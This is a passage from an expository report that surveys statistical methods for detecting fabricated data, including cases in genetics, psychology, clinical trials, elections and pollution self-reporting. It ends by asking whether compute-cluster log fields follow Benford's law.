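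Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019) go further in *Mendel's pea crosses* and deny that the data are remarkable at all. They add four plants that Mendel had described as extremes, including one with 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled ones. This raises the chi-square to between 86 and 91 for 88 ratios, which is about what the theory predicts. However, Mendel picked these four from about 500 plants because they were extreme, and by the usual formula they contribute about 41 of that chi-square. Ellis and colleagues reply that the single plants already in the analysis were not a random sample either. But without any of the single plants, Fisher's table still has a chi-square of 29.1 where 64 is expected.

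They also suggest that Mendel scored two of the traits on the same plants, in which case not all the comparisons were independent. Dependence makes an unusual total more likely, but it does not lower the average total of 84, and one overlapping pair could not account for a shortfall of 42.

The peas themselves do not seem to be the reason Mendel's ratios fit so closely. Sussmilch, Ross and Reid (2022), who review both sides in *Mendel*, report that ratios published by other pea geneticists since 1927 do not fit too closely. The remaining explanations are selective reporting, generous classification of doubtful seeds and plants, and deliberate falsification. Nobody has established which is right, though Mendel's laws are correct in any case. Selective reporting matters most to an inspector, because omission alone can make genuine records look too good.

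### Groups that resemble each other too closely

Simonsohn applied Fisher's reasoning to studies without a precise theory to fit. Lawrence Sanna and colleagues reported in 2011 that people behave more kindly in high places. In one experiment, participants stood on a stage, in an orchestra pit or at ordinary height, and then poured hot sauce for somebody else to eat. The average amounts differed greatly, at 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the standard deviations were nearly identical, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65 grams.

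With 15 people in each group, each standard deviation has a standard error of about 25.11/√30, or 4.6 grams, so in genuine data the three standard deviations should usually be several grams apart. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, drawing each group from a normal distribution with the reported mean and the same true spread. This assumption favored Sanna, because any differences in true spread would make similar standard deviations less likely. Only 1.3 percent of the simulations produced standard deviations as similar as the reported ones.

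That would be weak evidence for an accusation, so Simonsohn combined it with the results of two other experiments in the paper, which had probabilities of 5.3 and 2.6 percent. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had results as similar as those in the three experiments together. When Simonsohn obtained the raw data, he found that the ranges were also too similar. In one experiment, the gap between the largest and smallest values was 10 in all three groups, and in another it was 76, 76 and 74.

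Simonsohn had run the test because the numbers looked odd, and anyone who searches enough papers will find some odd numbers. He therefore also tested data that had not prompted his suspicion. Other researchers who used similar methods had much more varied standard deviations, while an earlier paper by Sanna had a pattern that chance would produce less than once in 58 billion times. Simonsohn also compared 17 sets of groups from Sanna's papers with 39 from a recent journal issue. The standard deviations were within a quarter of a standard error of each other in all of Sanna's sets but in only four of the others.

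The second psychologist, Dirk Smeesters, had reported means that were too similar. In an experiment with 169 people in 12 groups, six groups were supposed to do well on a quiz and six badly. Within each set of six, the means differed by only about 31 percent of a standard error, and means that similar appeared in only 21 of 100,000 simulations. The individual scores were also spread too evenly. In nine groups the most common score appeared three times, and in the other three it appeared twice. Simulations based on the raw data produced so little repetition only 21 times in 100,000. No simulation showed both signs, and because the two were nearly unrelated in the simulations, together they were much stronger evidence than either alone.

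Smeesters suggested that coding mistakes might explain the results. Simonsohn answered that mistakes in marking a quiz add noise, whereas these data had too little. Smeesters and Sanna, the two psychologists whose data Simonsohn had questioned, resigned after their institutions began investigations. According to Discover, Smeesters admitted selecting data to get a significant result, and his university announced that two papers would be retracted.

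Analysts can look for the same fault in medical trials, because random assignment lets them calculate how much the groups should differ before treatment. If age, weight and blood pressure are always almost identical across groups, the balance is better than chance should produce, while frequent wide differences suggest the assignment may have gone wrong. Over many honest trials, the p-values for these baseline differences should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

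John Carlisle, a British anesthetist, used this principle in *The Analysis of 168 Randomised Controlled Trials to Test Data Integrity* (2012) to examine trials by the Japanese anesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii. For 28 of 33 variables, the published values did not have the distribution that random assignment should produce, and for some the probability of this happening by chance was below 1 in 10^33. German doctors had already complained in a 2000 letter to a journal that Fujii's results were "incredibly nice". A Japanese investigation concluded in 2012 that Fujii had fabricated data in 172 papers, including 126 entirely invented trials.

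Carlisle's method has a weakness when an analyst combines several variables from one trial. Heavier people tend to be taller and have higher blood pressure, so a chance imbalance in weight will often come with others. A common way to combine k variables is to convert each p-value to a z-score, add the scores and divide by √k. If the scores are independent, the result has a standard deviation of 1. If each pair has a correlation r, the standard deviation is

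√(1 + (k − 1)r)

With ten scores and a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the combined score is 1.92. An analyst who ignores the correlation and uses a cutoff of 3.09, expecting to flag 1 in 1,000 honest trials, would flag about 54. Rounded averages can also cause false alarms, since two groups with slightly different mean ages may both be reported as 47.

A test can correctly flag a problem in data that nobody fabricated. In a 2017 survey of 5,087 trials, Carlisle flagged PREDIMED, a large Spanish study of the Mediterranean diet. The investigators then found that some members of the same household had been given the same diet without being randomized separately, and that one site had assigned whole clinics to a diet. The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted the paper in 2018 and published a corrected version.

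### Data without the usual clumps

A baseline imbalance was also the first sign of trouble in a 2012 study of honesty. Shu, Mazar and colleagues reported that customers of an American car insurer declared about 2,400 more miles if they signed a promise of truthfulness at the top of the form instead of the bottom. When the researchers reexamined the data in 2020, they found that the two groups had differed by about 15,000 miles before the experiment. They suspected faulty random assignment and posted the data file.

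Anonymous researchers who downloaded the data found a more serious problem in the mileage figures, and the blog Data Colada published the evidence with them in 2021. The file held 13,488 policies, each with an earlier and a later odometer reading for up to four cars, from which the distance driven can be calculated. In ordinary traffic data, many people drive a moderate amount and few drive very little or very much. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For their first car, 1,313 customers had driven between 40,000 and 45,000 miles, 1,339 had driven between 45,000 and 50,000, and none had driven farther.

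Data Colada used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare these distances with an even distribution. The test calculates the share of distances below each mileage. For an even distribution, that share rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 percent, and the test measures the largest gap between the data and that line. The p-value was 0.84, so the test could not distinguish the distances from the output of a random number generator. A close fit is not evidence of fraud when theory predicts it, but a theory predicting this one would need drivers to be as likely to cover 40,000 miles as 10,000, and never to exceed 50,000.

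The later readings also lacked round numbers. Many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000, as expected when people report mileage by hand, but in the later ones 17,498 was as likely to appear as 17,500. Evenly distributed terminal digits support the authenticity of a radioactivity count, because a machine records it. In numbers that thousands of people supposedly wrote down, they suggest that a machine generated the data. Likewise, a job's time limit should tend to be a round number if a person chose it, while the seconds in its timestamps should be evenly distributed because a machine records them.

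The journal retracted the honesty paper. The insurer, which Data Colada's *Clusterfake* identifies as The Hartford, said in 2023 that someone had substantially altered its data after it supplied the data. Nobody has publicly established who altered it. The economist Dan Ariely, the only author who had dealt with the insurer, has denied falsifying the data.

A forger can avoid an implausible distribution by copying one from real data. In 2014 Michael LaCour and Donald Green reported in *Science* that a short conversation with a gay canvasser durably changed voters' views of same-sex marriage. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, compared the study's first round of answers with an existing national survey. On a 0-to-100 scale of feelings about gay people, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test found no significant difference between the two distributions, although the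 study's answers supposedly came from a particular group of California voters and the survey covered the whole country.

The later rounds looked like the first round with normally distributed noise added. Real respondents usually give similar answers from one round to the next, but a few change their minds, misread the scale or answer carelessly, which produces large jumps. LaCour's data had no such jumps. The polling company that had supposedly run the survey said it did not know of the project. Green asked for a retraction, and *Science* retracted the paper in May 2015 without LaCour's agreement.

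The borrowed values were genuine, as in a replayed log, so no test of the first round alone would have found much wrong. Broockman and colleagues needed to compare it with the survey they suspected was the source.

### Repeated counts

Laboratories often measure the same thing three times, which gives an analyst a small sample of chance variation. In *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, Pitt and Hill (2013) examined several hundred experiments from a laboratory where Helene Hill, a radiation biologist, had worked. Researchers there irradiated hamster cells, put samples in three dishes and counted the colonies that grew. Only the average of the three counts affected the conclusions. Someone who wanted a particular average could write it down as one of the counts, then add and subtract roughly equal amounts to get the other two.

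Triples made in this way often contain their own rounded average. For example, the counts on one notebook page were 70, 78 and 63, which average 70.3. The rounded average appeared in 690 of 1,343 complete triples (51 percent) from the researcher under suspicion, compared with 109 of 572 triples (19 percent) from nine colleagues who used the same or similar methods.

To judge whether chance could explain the gap, Pitt and Hill modeled the three counts as draws from one Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events. Under this model, the probability that a triple contains its average depends only on the expected count. It peaks at about 40 percent when that count is 3, then falls to 26 percent at 20 and below 14 percent at 100, because larger counts spread over more possible values.

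The sum of these probabilities over all the triples is the number expected from honest counting. For the suspected researcher, the expected number was 220, with a standard deviation of 13.4. The actual number was 690, about 35 standard deviations higher. For the colleagues, the model predicted 107.8 and the actual number was 109.

| Data | Triples | Expected to contain their average | Actual number |
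|---|---|---|---|
| Colony counts, suspected researcher | 1,343 | 220.3 | 690 |
| Colony counts, nine colleagues | 572 | 107.8 | 109 |
| Colony counts, outside laboratory | 49 | 7.9 | 3 |
| Machine cell counts, suspected researcher | 1,716 | 97.7 | 173 |
| Machine cell counts, colleagues | 929 | 39.9 | 36 |
| Machine cell counts, two outside laboratories | 217 | 8.2 | 1 |

The researchers copied the machine counts by hand from a particle counter's display into notebooks. The terminal digits of these counts gave the same result as the triples. If terminal digits are uniform, their chi-square exceeds 16.9 only 5 percent of the time. It was 456 for the suspected researcher's 5,155 numbers and 16.0 for the colleagues' 2,942. The suspected researcher's numbers also ended in a repeated digit, such as 44 or 77, 12.3 percent of the time, compared with 9.9 percent for the colleagues' numbers and an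 expected 10 percent.

The argument depends heavily on the colleagues' results. If a Poisson model did not describe real dishes and counting machines, their counts should have departed from it too, because the colleagues used the same equipment, though mostly at different times. The outside samples are small, but they show no sign that ordinary laboratories produce too many such triples.

Pitt and Hill concluded that the data were not genuine. Before their paper appeared, however, university and federal reviews had found too little evidence of misconduct, and the courts had rejected Hill's whistleblower suit. The numbers are very hard to attribute to chance, but that does not show what anyone did or intended.

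### Copied and misplaced records

A forger can get realistic values easily by copying genuine records, but the copies will match the originals. Some values also match by chance. If n values are drawn at random from m equally likely possibilities, about n(n − 1)/(2m) pairs will match. For 1,000 job durations drawn this way from the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is about six pairs, and genuine durations would match more often because they cluster. Coincidence becomes implausible when two records agree on several unrelated values.

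The odometer file contained copies that somebody had apparently tried to disguise. Of the earlier readings for the first car, exactly 6,744 were in the font Calibri and 6,744 in Cambria. Data Colada found that records in one font closely matched records in the other. Each of the 22 Calibri customers with four cars had a Cambria counterpart whose four readings were all higher, by less than 1,000 miles. The original readings had many round numbers and the copies did not, as if a program had made each copy by adding a random amount to the original.

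Exact matching would have missed most of these pairs. Data Colada found them by looking at rare records, such as policies with four cars or with a car that had passed 350,000 miles, where a close match is least likely to be a coincidence. To check the pattern as a whole, they simulated splitting the fourth-car readings into two halves a million times, with the splits designed to make the halves as similar as possible. No simulated split produced halves as similar as those in the actual data.

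Duplicates can also appear in more than one dataset. In another suspected case, Data Colada compared estimates of a coin's size from two experiments with different participants. When sorted from smallest to largest, both lists began with one 2, four 3s and five 4s, and the remaining values were almost identical. The data also lacked relationships that real answers have. People who feel ashamed tend to feel embarrassed, but the ratings of these two feelings had a correlation of −0.27.

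A more recent case shows how long such evidence can remain available. In 2026 the blog Data Colada presented evidence of fraud in a 2002 study of procrastination by Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch. The study had found that people work better with evenly spaced deadlines, and a new attempt to replicate it had failed. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* explains that the evidence came from spreadsheets the economist Kyle Hyndman had received in 2006 as a doctoral student. Ynetnews' *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation* reports that the anomalies included duplicated observations.

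Wertenbroch, who never had access to the data, called the evidence of tampering "convincing" and asked *Psychological Science* to retract the paper. In a statement titled *An Update*, Ariely (2026) acknowledged "serious anomalies" but said the surviving records were not enough to answer the questions about them. The journal has retracted the paper. It is Ariely's second retraction, after the honesty paper, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*.

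The order of records can show that someone changed them, even when the values alone do not. In 2023 Data Colada described evidence of fraud in four papers co-authored by the Harvard professor Francesca Gino. In some of the files, a few rows were out of sorted order, and those rows strongly favored the hypothesis. According to Data Colada's *Fake data* page, journals retracted all four papers, and Harvard's investigation found direct evidence of data tampering. Gino denies wrongdoing, and a lawsuit against Harvard was still open in July 2026. Cluster logs also have a natural order, given by their job numbers.

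### Which tests need a comparison group?

All of these tests compare data with an expectation. Sometimes that expectation follows from the study's design or simple arithmetic, so an analyst needs only the suspect data. In other cases, the analyst has to find genuine data of the same kind to derive it from.

| Test | Source of the expected result | Can it work from the suspect data alone? |
|---|---|---|
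| Impossible percentages or totals | Arithmetic | Yes |
| Fit to a theory | The theory's predicted ratios | Yes |
| Similar means or standard deviations | Simulated random sampling | Yes |
| Balance before treatment | Random assignment | Yes, if correlations are known |
| Triples that contain their average | Poisson model of counting | Yes, but colleagues' counts are needed to check the model |
| Near-duplicate records | Calculated rate of chance matches | Yes, if genuine records rarely repeat |
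| Broken row order | The order of the rest of the file | Yes |
| Shape of a distribution, including outliers | Comparable genuine data | No |
| Missing round numbers | Numbers reported by similar people | No |
| Borrowed distribution | The suspected source | No |

Most of the tests that use only the data rely on randomness that scientists built into their experiments or could describe with a simple model. A cluster has no equivalent, because users do not submit jobs at random and no theory predicts how long the jobs should run. One user may submit 500 nearly identical jobs in a minute, which would look like copying in a table of experimental subjects. An inspector therefore needs a measured reference distribution before applying Fisher's chi-square or Simonsohn's simulations to job durations.

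The arithmetic and ordering checks carry over more easily. A job's end time minus its start time must equal its recorded duration, and a chip reserved for one job should not be reserved for another at the same time. Duplicate searches carry over in part, but an inspector has to know how often genuine jobs and traces repeat. The inspector also needs genuine logs from comparable clusters to judge the distribution of job durations, the clumps at round time limits and the noise in a utilization trace.

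## How accurate are these tests when the truth is known?

Famous cases show that statistical tests can expose fabrication, but not how often they do. Those cases leave out the forgers whom the tests missed and include few of the honest researchers whom they flagged. Measuring a test's power and false-alarm rate requires running it on records already known to be genuine or fabricated.

### Psychologists who fabricated data on request

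Hartgerink (2020), in *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science*, describes two experiments of this kind, run with three colleagues. In one, 39 psychology researchers invented results for four studies of anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have just seen. Each made up 32 figures, which were the averages and standard deviations for imaginary men and women shown a high or a low number. The genuine results came from 36 laboratories that had run the same four studies for Many Labs, a large international project to repeat well-known experiments.

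In the other experiment, 28 academics, nearly all from Dutch universities, invented more detailed data for the Stroop task. People doing this task name the color a word is printed in, and they slow down when the word names a different color. Each academic made up an average response time and a standard deviation for each of 25 imaginary participants, once for matching words and again for conflicting ones. The 21 genuine datasets came from Many Labs.

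The forgers knew that someone would test their data, but not how. They could earn a gift card or cash for taking part, and more if their forgery was among the three hardest to detect. The table shows the probability that each test rated a random forged dataset as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing again scores 0.5.

| Test | Anchoring (39 forged, 36 genuine) | Stroop task (28 forged, 21 genuine) |
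|---|---|---|
| Size of the main effect | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Standard deviations too similar (best version) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Correlations between the reported values | not tried | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Too many high p-values | 0.50 to 0.52 | not tried |
| First digits against Benford's law | not tried | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Terminal digits | not tried | 0.38 to 0.51 |

Effect size distinguished forged data from genuine data well because the forgers exaggerated their effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median strength of the forged anchoring effects was 0.89, compared with 0.66 for the genuine ones. In the Stroop experiment, only 3 of the 28 forged effects fell within the range of the genuine effects. Psychologists who invent data usually want a striking result, but a lab that invents a job wants it to look ordinary, so this test may not work as well on cluster logs.

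Comparing standard deviations, the method Simonsohn had used against Sanna, at first could not separate forged from genuine datasets. The planned test assumed that the standard deviations from all four anchoring studies should be equally variable, although the studies concerned quantities as different as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born in the United States each day. One measure of similarity flagged none of the 75 datasets, and another flagged all of them. After seeing this, Hartgerink and colleagues regrouped the standard deviations so that the test compared only comparable ones. The revised test flagged 9 of the 39 forgeries, a power of 23 percent, and none of the 36 genuine datasets. Thirty-six datasets are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate, because a test that wrongly flags 8 percent of genuine datasets would still have a 5 percent chance of flagging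 none of them.

In the Stroop experiment, the same kind of test separated forged from genuine data perfectly. However, all 49 datasets had p-values of 0.006 or less, so an analyst using the usual 5 percent threshold would have accused every honest laboratory. The model used to calculate the p-values evidently did not describe real response times. The test could therefore only rank the datasets, which is useful only if the analyst has genuine ones to compare against.

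The digit tests did badly. The Benford's law test flagged all 28 forged sets of average response times and all 21 genuine ones, and the forged averages fitted the law better. Hartgerink had expected the law to fail here, because almost everyone responds within a narrow range of times. The terminal digit test's failure was more surprising, since earlier experiments had found that people are bad at inventing terminal digits. It flagged at most 2 of the 28 forgeries, along with 2 of the 21 genuine datasets. But each test had only 25 numbers, or 2.5 for each possible digit, while Diekmann had collected up to 100 from each student. A cluster log has many thousands, so this failure is only weak evidence against testing terminal digits in cluster logs.

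Many of the forgers used a random number generator, 11 in the anchoring experiment and 19 in the Stroop experiment. Their anchoring effects were harder to recognize, with an average score of 0.60, compared with 0.80 for the other forgers, but the Stroop experiment showed no consistent difference. The groups are too small to establish whether using a generator makes fabricated data harder to detect.

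Combining several tests did not reliably help either. The planned combination for the anchoring data flagged 19 forgeries but also 16 of the 36 genuine datasets, because it included tests that did not work. A combination for the Stroop data scored 0.96, less than the comparison of standard deviations scored alone. Some of the Stroop scores are probably too high. For example, the test of correlations compared the genuine datasets with a standard calculated from those same datasets, which makes them look more normal than new ones would. The preprint of this work, *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), advises against applying such tests widely or automatically and recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic.

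### Forgeries planted in clinical trials

Unlike psychologists, who had to borrow a comparison group, an analyst of a clinical trial can compare each hospital with all the others, because many hospitals follow the same protocol. An analyst might compare teams that share a cluster in the same way, although their work varies more than the treatment of patients in one trial.

O'Kelly (2004), in *Using statistical techniques to detect fraud*, reports a small blind test. Three physicians invented scores on a depression scale for patients at three sites, and the experimenters mixed these with data from 18 genuine sites. A statistician who did not know how many forgeries there were looked for unusual averages and correlations. The statistician identified one of the three forged sites and wrongly suspected one of the 18 genuine ones, a false-alarm rate of about 6 percent. Three forgeries are far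 too few to estimate power, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 1 to 91 percent.

In a later experiment, specialists planted fabricated data for 43 patients at 7 of the 178 sites in a lung-disease trial. A team of statisticians, doctors and trial monitors examined the test results and devised a rule for flagging sites. The rule flagged 6 of the 7 sites with fabricated data, but also 39 of the other 171, or 23 percent. In a version of the trial with about 60 sites, it flagged only 3 of the 7 and 8 others. With that many false alarms, the rule is useful mainly for deciding which sites to visit.

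Other researchers have worked with real fraud. Pogue, Devereaux and colleagues, in *Central statistical monitoring* (2013), built fraud-prediction scores using a trial in which fabrication was documented at 9 of 109 centers. Scores fitted to known forgeries tend to do better on those forgeries than on new ones, so they need to be tested on another trial. de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (2022), avoided this problem by searching for unusual sites in general, which requires no examples of fraud. Most of them work for CluePoints, a company that sells such monitoring. In a trial with one known fraudulent site, their method ranked that site as the second most unusual of 60. Its laboratory results and vital signs varied too little, and it had reported no minor side effects. A single success cannot give an error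 rate, and a site not known to be fraudulent ranked higher.

In routine use, most alarms do not lead to a confirmed problem. *Detecting Fraud in Clinical Trials Using Statistical Data Monitoring*, in Applied Clinical Trials, reports that CluePoints raised nearly 30,000 alarms about continuous measurements, such as blood pressure, in 786 studies. Reviewers judged 32 percent of these to be real issues, including carelessness as well as fraud. The true share could be higher, because reviewers tend not to pursue a site whose values vary too little if the values themselves look normal. *A Data Anomaly Detection Tool for Site Selection at FDA*, by Wang, Schuette and Kam, lists causes of anomalies other than tampering, including a badly calibrated thermometer and a site whose patients differ from those at other sites.

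### Retracted papers and machine-made tables

Volunteers who fabricate data for a gift card may not do it the way real fraudsters do. The master's thesis *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) therefore compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers, generally from the same journals and years. Effect size again best distinguished the retracted papers from the others. The median difference between experimental groups was 0.95 standard deviations in the retracted papers and 0.57 in the comparison papers. Crone could test 36 retracted papers individually, and 19 of them reported significantly larger effects than their comparison papers. This suggests that the test detects about half of fraudulent papers, but Crone did not test the comparison papers in the same way, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

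The other tests did not distinguish the two groups. A search for suspicious sets of p-values flagged none of the retracted papers and 3 percent of the honest ones. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible, much as Hill did with Benford's 5.5 percent. About 98 percent of the averages in each group passed. The test uses the number of participants, which Crone often had to estimate, so it may have missed some impossible averages.

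The retracted papers also contained fewer ordinary mistakes. Crone used software to recalculate p-values from each paper's other reported figures, and found a minor discrepancy in 5.9 percent of tests in the retracted papers and 9.3 percent in the others. Forgers may check their figures more carefully, or may make up figures that agree. Either way, an inspector who treats arithmetic errors in a log as a sign of fraud could suspect an honest log and miss a fabricated one. The difference needs confirming because the 70 papers are not the work of 70 independent forgers. Crone notes that Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for dozens of studies, has many retractions in the journals that dominate the sample.

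In *Can We Mathematically Spot Possible Manipulation of Results in Research Manuscripts*, Lazebnik and Gorlitsky (2023) got better results with a test based on Benford's law. They took 100 public datasets from many fields and added random noise to half of them. The test caught 36 of the 50 altered datasets and wrongly flagged 7 of the 50 originals. The noise was a convenient substitute for fraud, but few forgers would alter data that way, so the 72 percent detection rate may not apply to real cases.

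Lazebnik and Gorlitsky then tested 100 recent economics papers and reported signs of manipulation in 3 percent of them at a confidence level of 96 percent. This conclusion is probably wrong. At confidence levels of 90, 92, 94, 96 and 98 percent, the test flagged 12, 8, 6, 3 and 2 papers. If those levels have their usual meaning, it would flag about 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 papers even if none of the economists had manipulated anything.

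For *TAB-AUDIT*, Huang, Peng and Qu (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 976 papers about language technology with invented results, and collected 1,012 recent papers by human researchers. Three doctoral students tried to tell 25 invented tables from 25 genuine ones and scored 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Huang and colleagues then trained a classifier on several features of each table. One feature compared how well a language model could predict the numbers with how well it could predict the row and column labels. Simpler features included how often values repeated and whether columns ran in order. The invented tables were tidier than the genuine ones, with more repetition, smoother progressions and fewer decimal places.

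The best classifier caught 93 percent of GPT-4o's papers and wrongly flagged about 5 percent of the human ones. On papers by the newer GPT-5.2, it caught only 22 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Its overall score fell only from 0.99 to 0.88, so such a score can stay fairly high even when the classifier catches far fewer fabrications at the low false-alarm rates an accuser needs. The classifier may also have learned partly to recognize how a model formats a table, because all the invented tables came from an AI model and all the genuine ones from human authors. A fairer test would include real results that a model had written up.

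### The dispute over digit tests in elections

Election results contain thousands of numbers from officials who might have reason to alter them. The first digits of vote counts are of little use, because precincts are often similar in size and their counts fall within a narrow range. The political scientist Walter Mebane therefore proposed comparing the second digits with Benford's law. He meant the test to guide recounts, not to prove fraud. Every precinct would have some chance of a full manual recount, and those with suspicious digits would have a much higher chance.

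Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook (2011), in *Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud*, tried digit tests on simulated elections, both fair and fraudulent, and on real elections where other evidence indicated either widespread fraud or very little. They found that the tests missed some fraudulent elections and flagged some fair ones, and they compared the success rate to "a toss of a coin". If they are right, the tests would be no better than drawing lots for choosing which precincts to recount.

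Mebane's *Comment on "Benford's Law and the Detection of Election Fraud"* (2011) argues that the simulation did not resemble any actual election, and that Deckert and colleagues applied the test to totals for the wrong kinds of area and ignored existing work on Russian elections. Some of these objections may be justified, but they do not show that the test is accurate. Mebane accepts that the expected digits must account for ordinary features of elections, such as people voting strategically for a candidate who is not their favorite. Analysts therefore can't calculate the expected digits without studying genuine examples, and being able to do so was the main attraction of Benford's law. Mebane concludes that the usefulness of the tests "remains an open question".

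Beber and Scacco, in *What the Numbers Say* (2012), preferred to test the last digits of vote counts, because these should be nearly uniform under much weaker assumptions. This reduces the risk of accusing honest officials, but the test can still miss fraud. Digits can also look suspicious because they fit the expected distribution too well. The *Report on the Identification of Electoral Irregularities by Statistical Methods* describes a case in which Kalinin and Mebane found that the average second digit matched Benford's law almost perfectly and the average last digit matched a uniform distribution. They thought the match was too close to be natural and took it for a deliberate signature by the fraudsters.

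The dispute continued because the two sides had no agreed set of elections where the truth had been established independently and errors could be counted. Cluster logs lack such a set too, and their digits may depend as heavily on how users behave as vote counts do on how people vote.

### Organizations that report on themselves

A lab under inspection is more like a polluter than a psychologist, because it measures its own activity, reports to an authority that has set a limit, and benefits if its figures stay below that limit. Researchers have closely studied such self-reporting in China, where cities and power plants reported their own pollution.

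Chinese cities used to publish a daily air pollution index, and a day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". The government judged local officials partly by how many such days they achieved. In *Effortless Perfection* (2014), Ghanem and Zhang tested whether the reports from 2001 to 2010 had a break at this threshold. Weather and traffic are about as likely to produce an index of 98 as one of 102, so honest reports should contain about as many days just above the threshold as just below it. If a city reported 80 days within a few points of 100, and each day were equally likely to fall on either side, 60 or more of them would be blue-sky days less than once in 100,000 times.

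Ghanem and Zhang found such a break in the reports of about half the cities. Suspicious reports were also more common on days when a false figure would have been hardest to notice. The test uses only the reports, so it cannot confirm how polluted the air really was. Officials who expected a reading of 103 might have closed factories or restricted traffic for a few hours, which would have truly brought the index below 100. Ghanem and Zhang therefore called their evidence suggestive.

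*Statistical corruption in Beijing's air quality data has likely ended in 2012* (Stoerk, 2016) compared the city's official air pollution readings from 2008 to 2013 with those from a monitor on the grounds of the US Embassy. The official data had too many days just below the blue-sky threshold and too few just above it, but the embassy's did not. Stoerk also tested both sets of readings against Benford's law, which is known to fit air pollution data. The official readings fitted it poorly until the end of 2012 and closely from 2013 onward, while the fit of the embassy's readings did not change.

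This is a much better use of Benford's law than most, because the embassy's readings provided a reference distribution from the same city in the same years. They make it unlikely that a change in the pollution itself altered the official digits. However, the authorities also changed how they measured air quality at the end of 2012, which could have affected the digits even if the earlier figures were honest. The embassy also measured fine particles at one place, whereas the older official index relied largely on coarser particles and combined readings from several stations. The break at the threshold is harder to explain by such differences, because the cutoff for a blue-sky day does not affect what an instrument measures.

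*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared coal plants' reported sulfur dioxide concentrations with satellite measurements over the plants. Stricter limits on sulfur dioxide took effect in July 2014, and they were tightest in certain heavily polluted regions. Plants then reported lower concentrations from their own chimney monitors. The satellite data supported the reported improvement in regions with less demanding limits, but not in the regions with the strictest ones. Plants there may have falsified readings or left out unfavorable ones.

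An innocent explanation is possible here too. A chimney monitor measures the concentration of sulfur dioxide in one plant's exhaust, but a satellite measures the total amount in the air over many square kilometers. Emissions from other factories could have masked a real reduction, especially in the industrial regions where the limits were tightest. A plant could also have cleaned its exhaust but then run for more hours, so that its total emissions did not fall. The comparison shows where the reports are least trustworthy, but finding out why would require visiting the plants.

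### What the more successful tests had in common

No experiment has varied the conditions for detection one at a time, so the evidence on why detection succeeds has to come from comparing studies that differ in several ways. Detailed data seem to help. Tests based on effect sizes and tests based on standard deviations both detected more forgeries in the Stroop experiment, where the forgers had to invent figures for every participant, than in the anchoring experiment, where they supplied only group results. The two experiments also used different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

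The evidence that tests need a good comparison group is stronger. In Hartgerink's study, tests that perfectly separated forged from genuine response times would have flagged every honest laboratory at standard thresholds. The comparison group must also suit the method. A test that learns from examples of forgery needs examples similar to the forgeries it will be used to detect, as the drop from 93 to 22 percent in *TAB-AUDIT* shows. A test that compares a record only with genuine ones needs no forged examples, but the genuine records must come from similar conditions.

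A specific hypothesis reduces false alarms because the analyst runs one test instead of dozens. Ghanem and Zhang knew where to look from the officials' incentives. Similarly, if an agreement capped a lab's monthly chip-hours, an inspector could check whether the reported totals bunch just below the cap. However, an honest lab's totals might also bunch there if it planned its work to stay within the rules, as a city's might if it closed its factories.

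An outside measurement is the only one of these advantages that does not depend on how skillfully someone invents numbers. The satellite comparison would have worked just as well if the plants had reported figures with perfect digits and realistic variation. For a cluster, an electricity meter outside the lab's control could provide such a measurement.

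## Do the numbers in cluster logs follow Benford's law?

An inspector using Benford's law wouldn't have to find a comparison group, because the law's probabilities come from a formula. But the test works only if genuine cluster records follow the law. Some log fields might, but others can't, even when the lab is honest.

| Field | Should genuine values follow the law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Job duration | Perhaps | Jobs can last seconds or days, but time limits cut some short |
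| Waiting time | Perhaps | Waits vary widely, but jobs that start at once have a wait of zero |
| Gap between hardware failures | Perhaps | Gaps vary widely, but logging can distort them |
| Chip-hours | Perhaps | They combine a duration with a chip count |
| Utilization (%) | No | Readings stop at 100, and busy chips stay near the top |
| Chips requested | No | Users choose from a few convenient sizes |
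| Date and time | No | The values depend on the calendar |
| Job number | No | The scheduler counts upward |

Some log fields can deviate widely from Benford's law. Computers often store a time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, and every such number from September 2001 to May 2033 begins with 1. If a chip stays between 90 and 99 percent busy, all its utilization readings begin with 9. Users often request chips in powers of two, and no power of two below 70 trillion begins with 7 or 9.

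If jobs start evenly throughout the day, only 12.9 percent of start times recorded as seconds since midnight begin with 1, against 30.1 percent under Benford's law. The mismatch occurs even though these values run from 0 to 86,399 and so cover almost five powers of ten. Changing the unit would not fix it. *On the Significands of Uniform Random Variables* (Berger and Twelves, 2018) calculates the smallest departure from the law that evenly distributed values can have under any rescaling.

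Failing the test on one of these fields therefore means nothing. If anything, an inspector should be more puzzled by job numbers that pass.

### How widely must the values vary?

The expected first digits can be calculated for any distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that a value is at most x. A duration in seconds begins with 3 if it lies between 3 and 4, between 30 and 40, between 300 and 400, and so on. Adding up the probabilities of all such intervals gives, for any digit d,

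P(d) = Σ [F((d + 1) × 10^k) − F(d × 10^k)]

where the sum runs over every whole number k, including negative ones.

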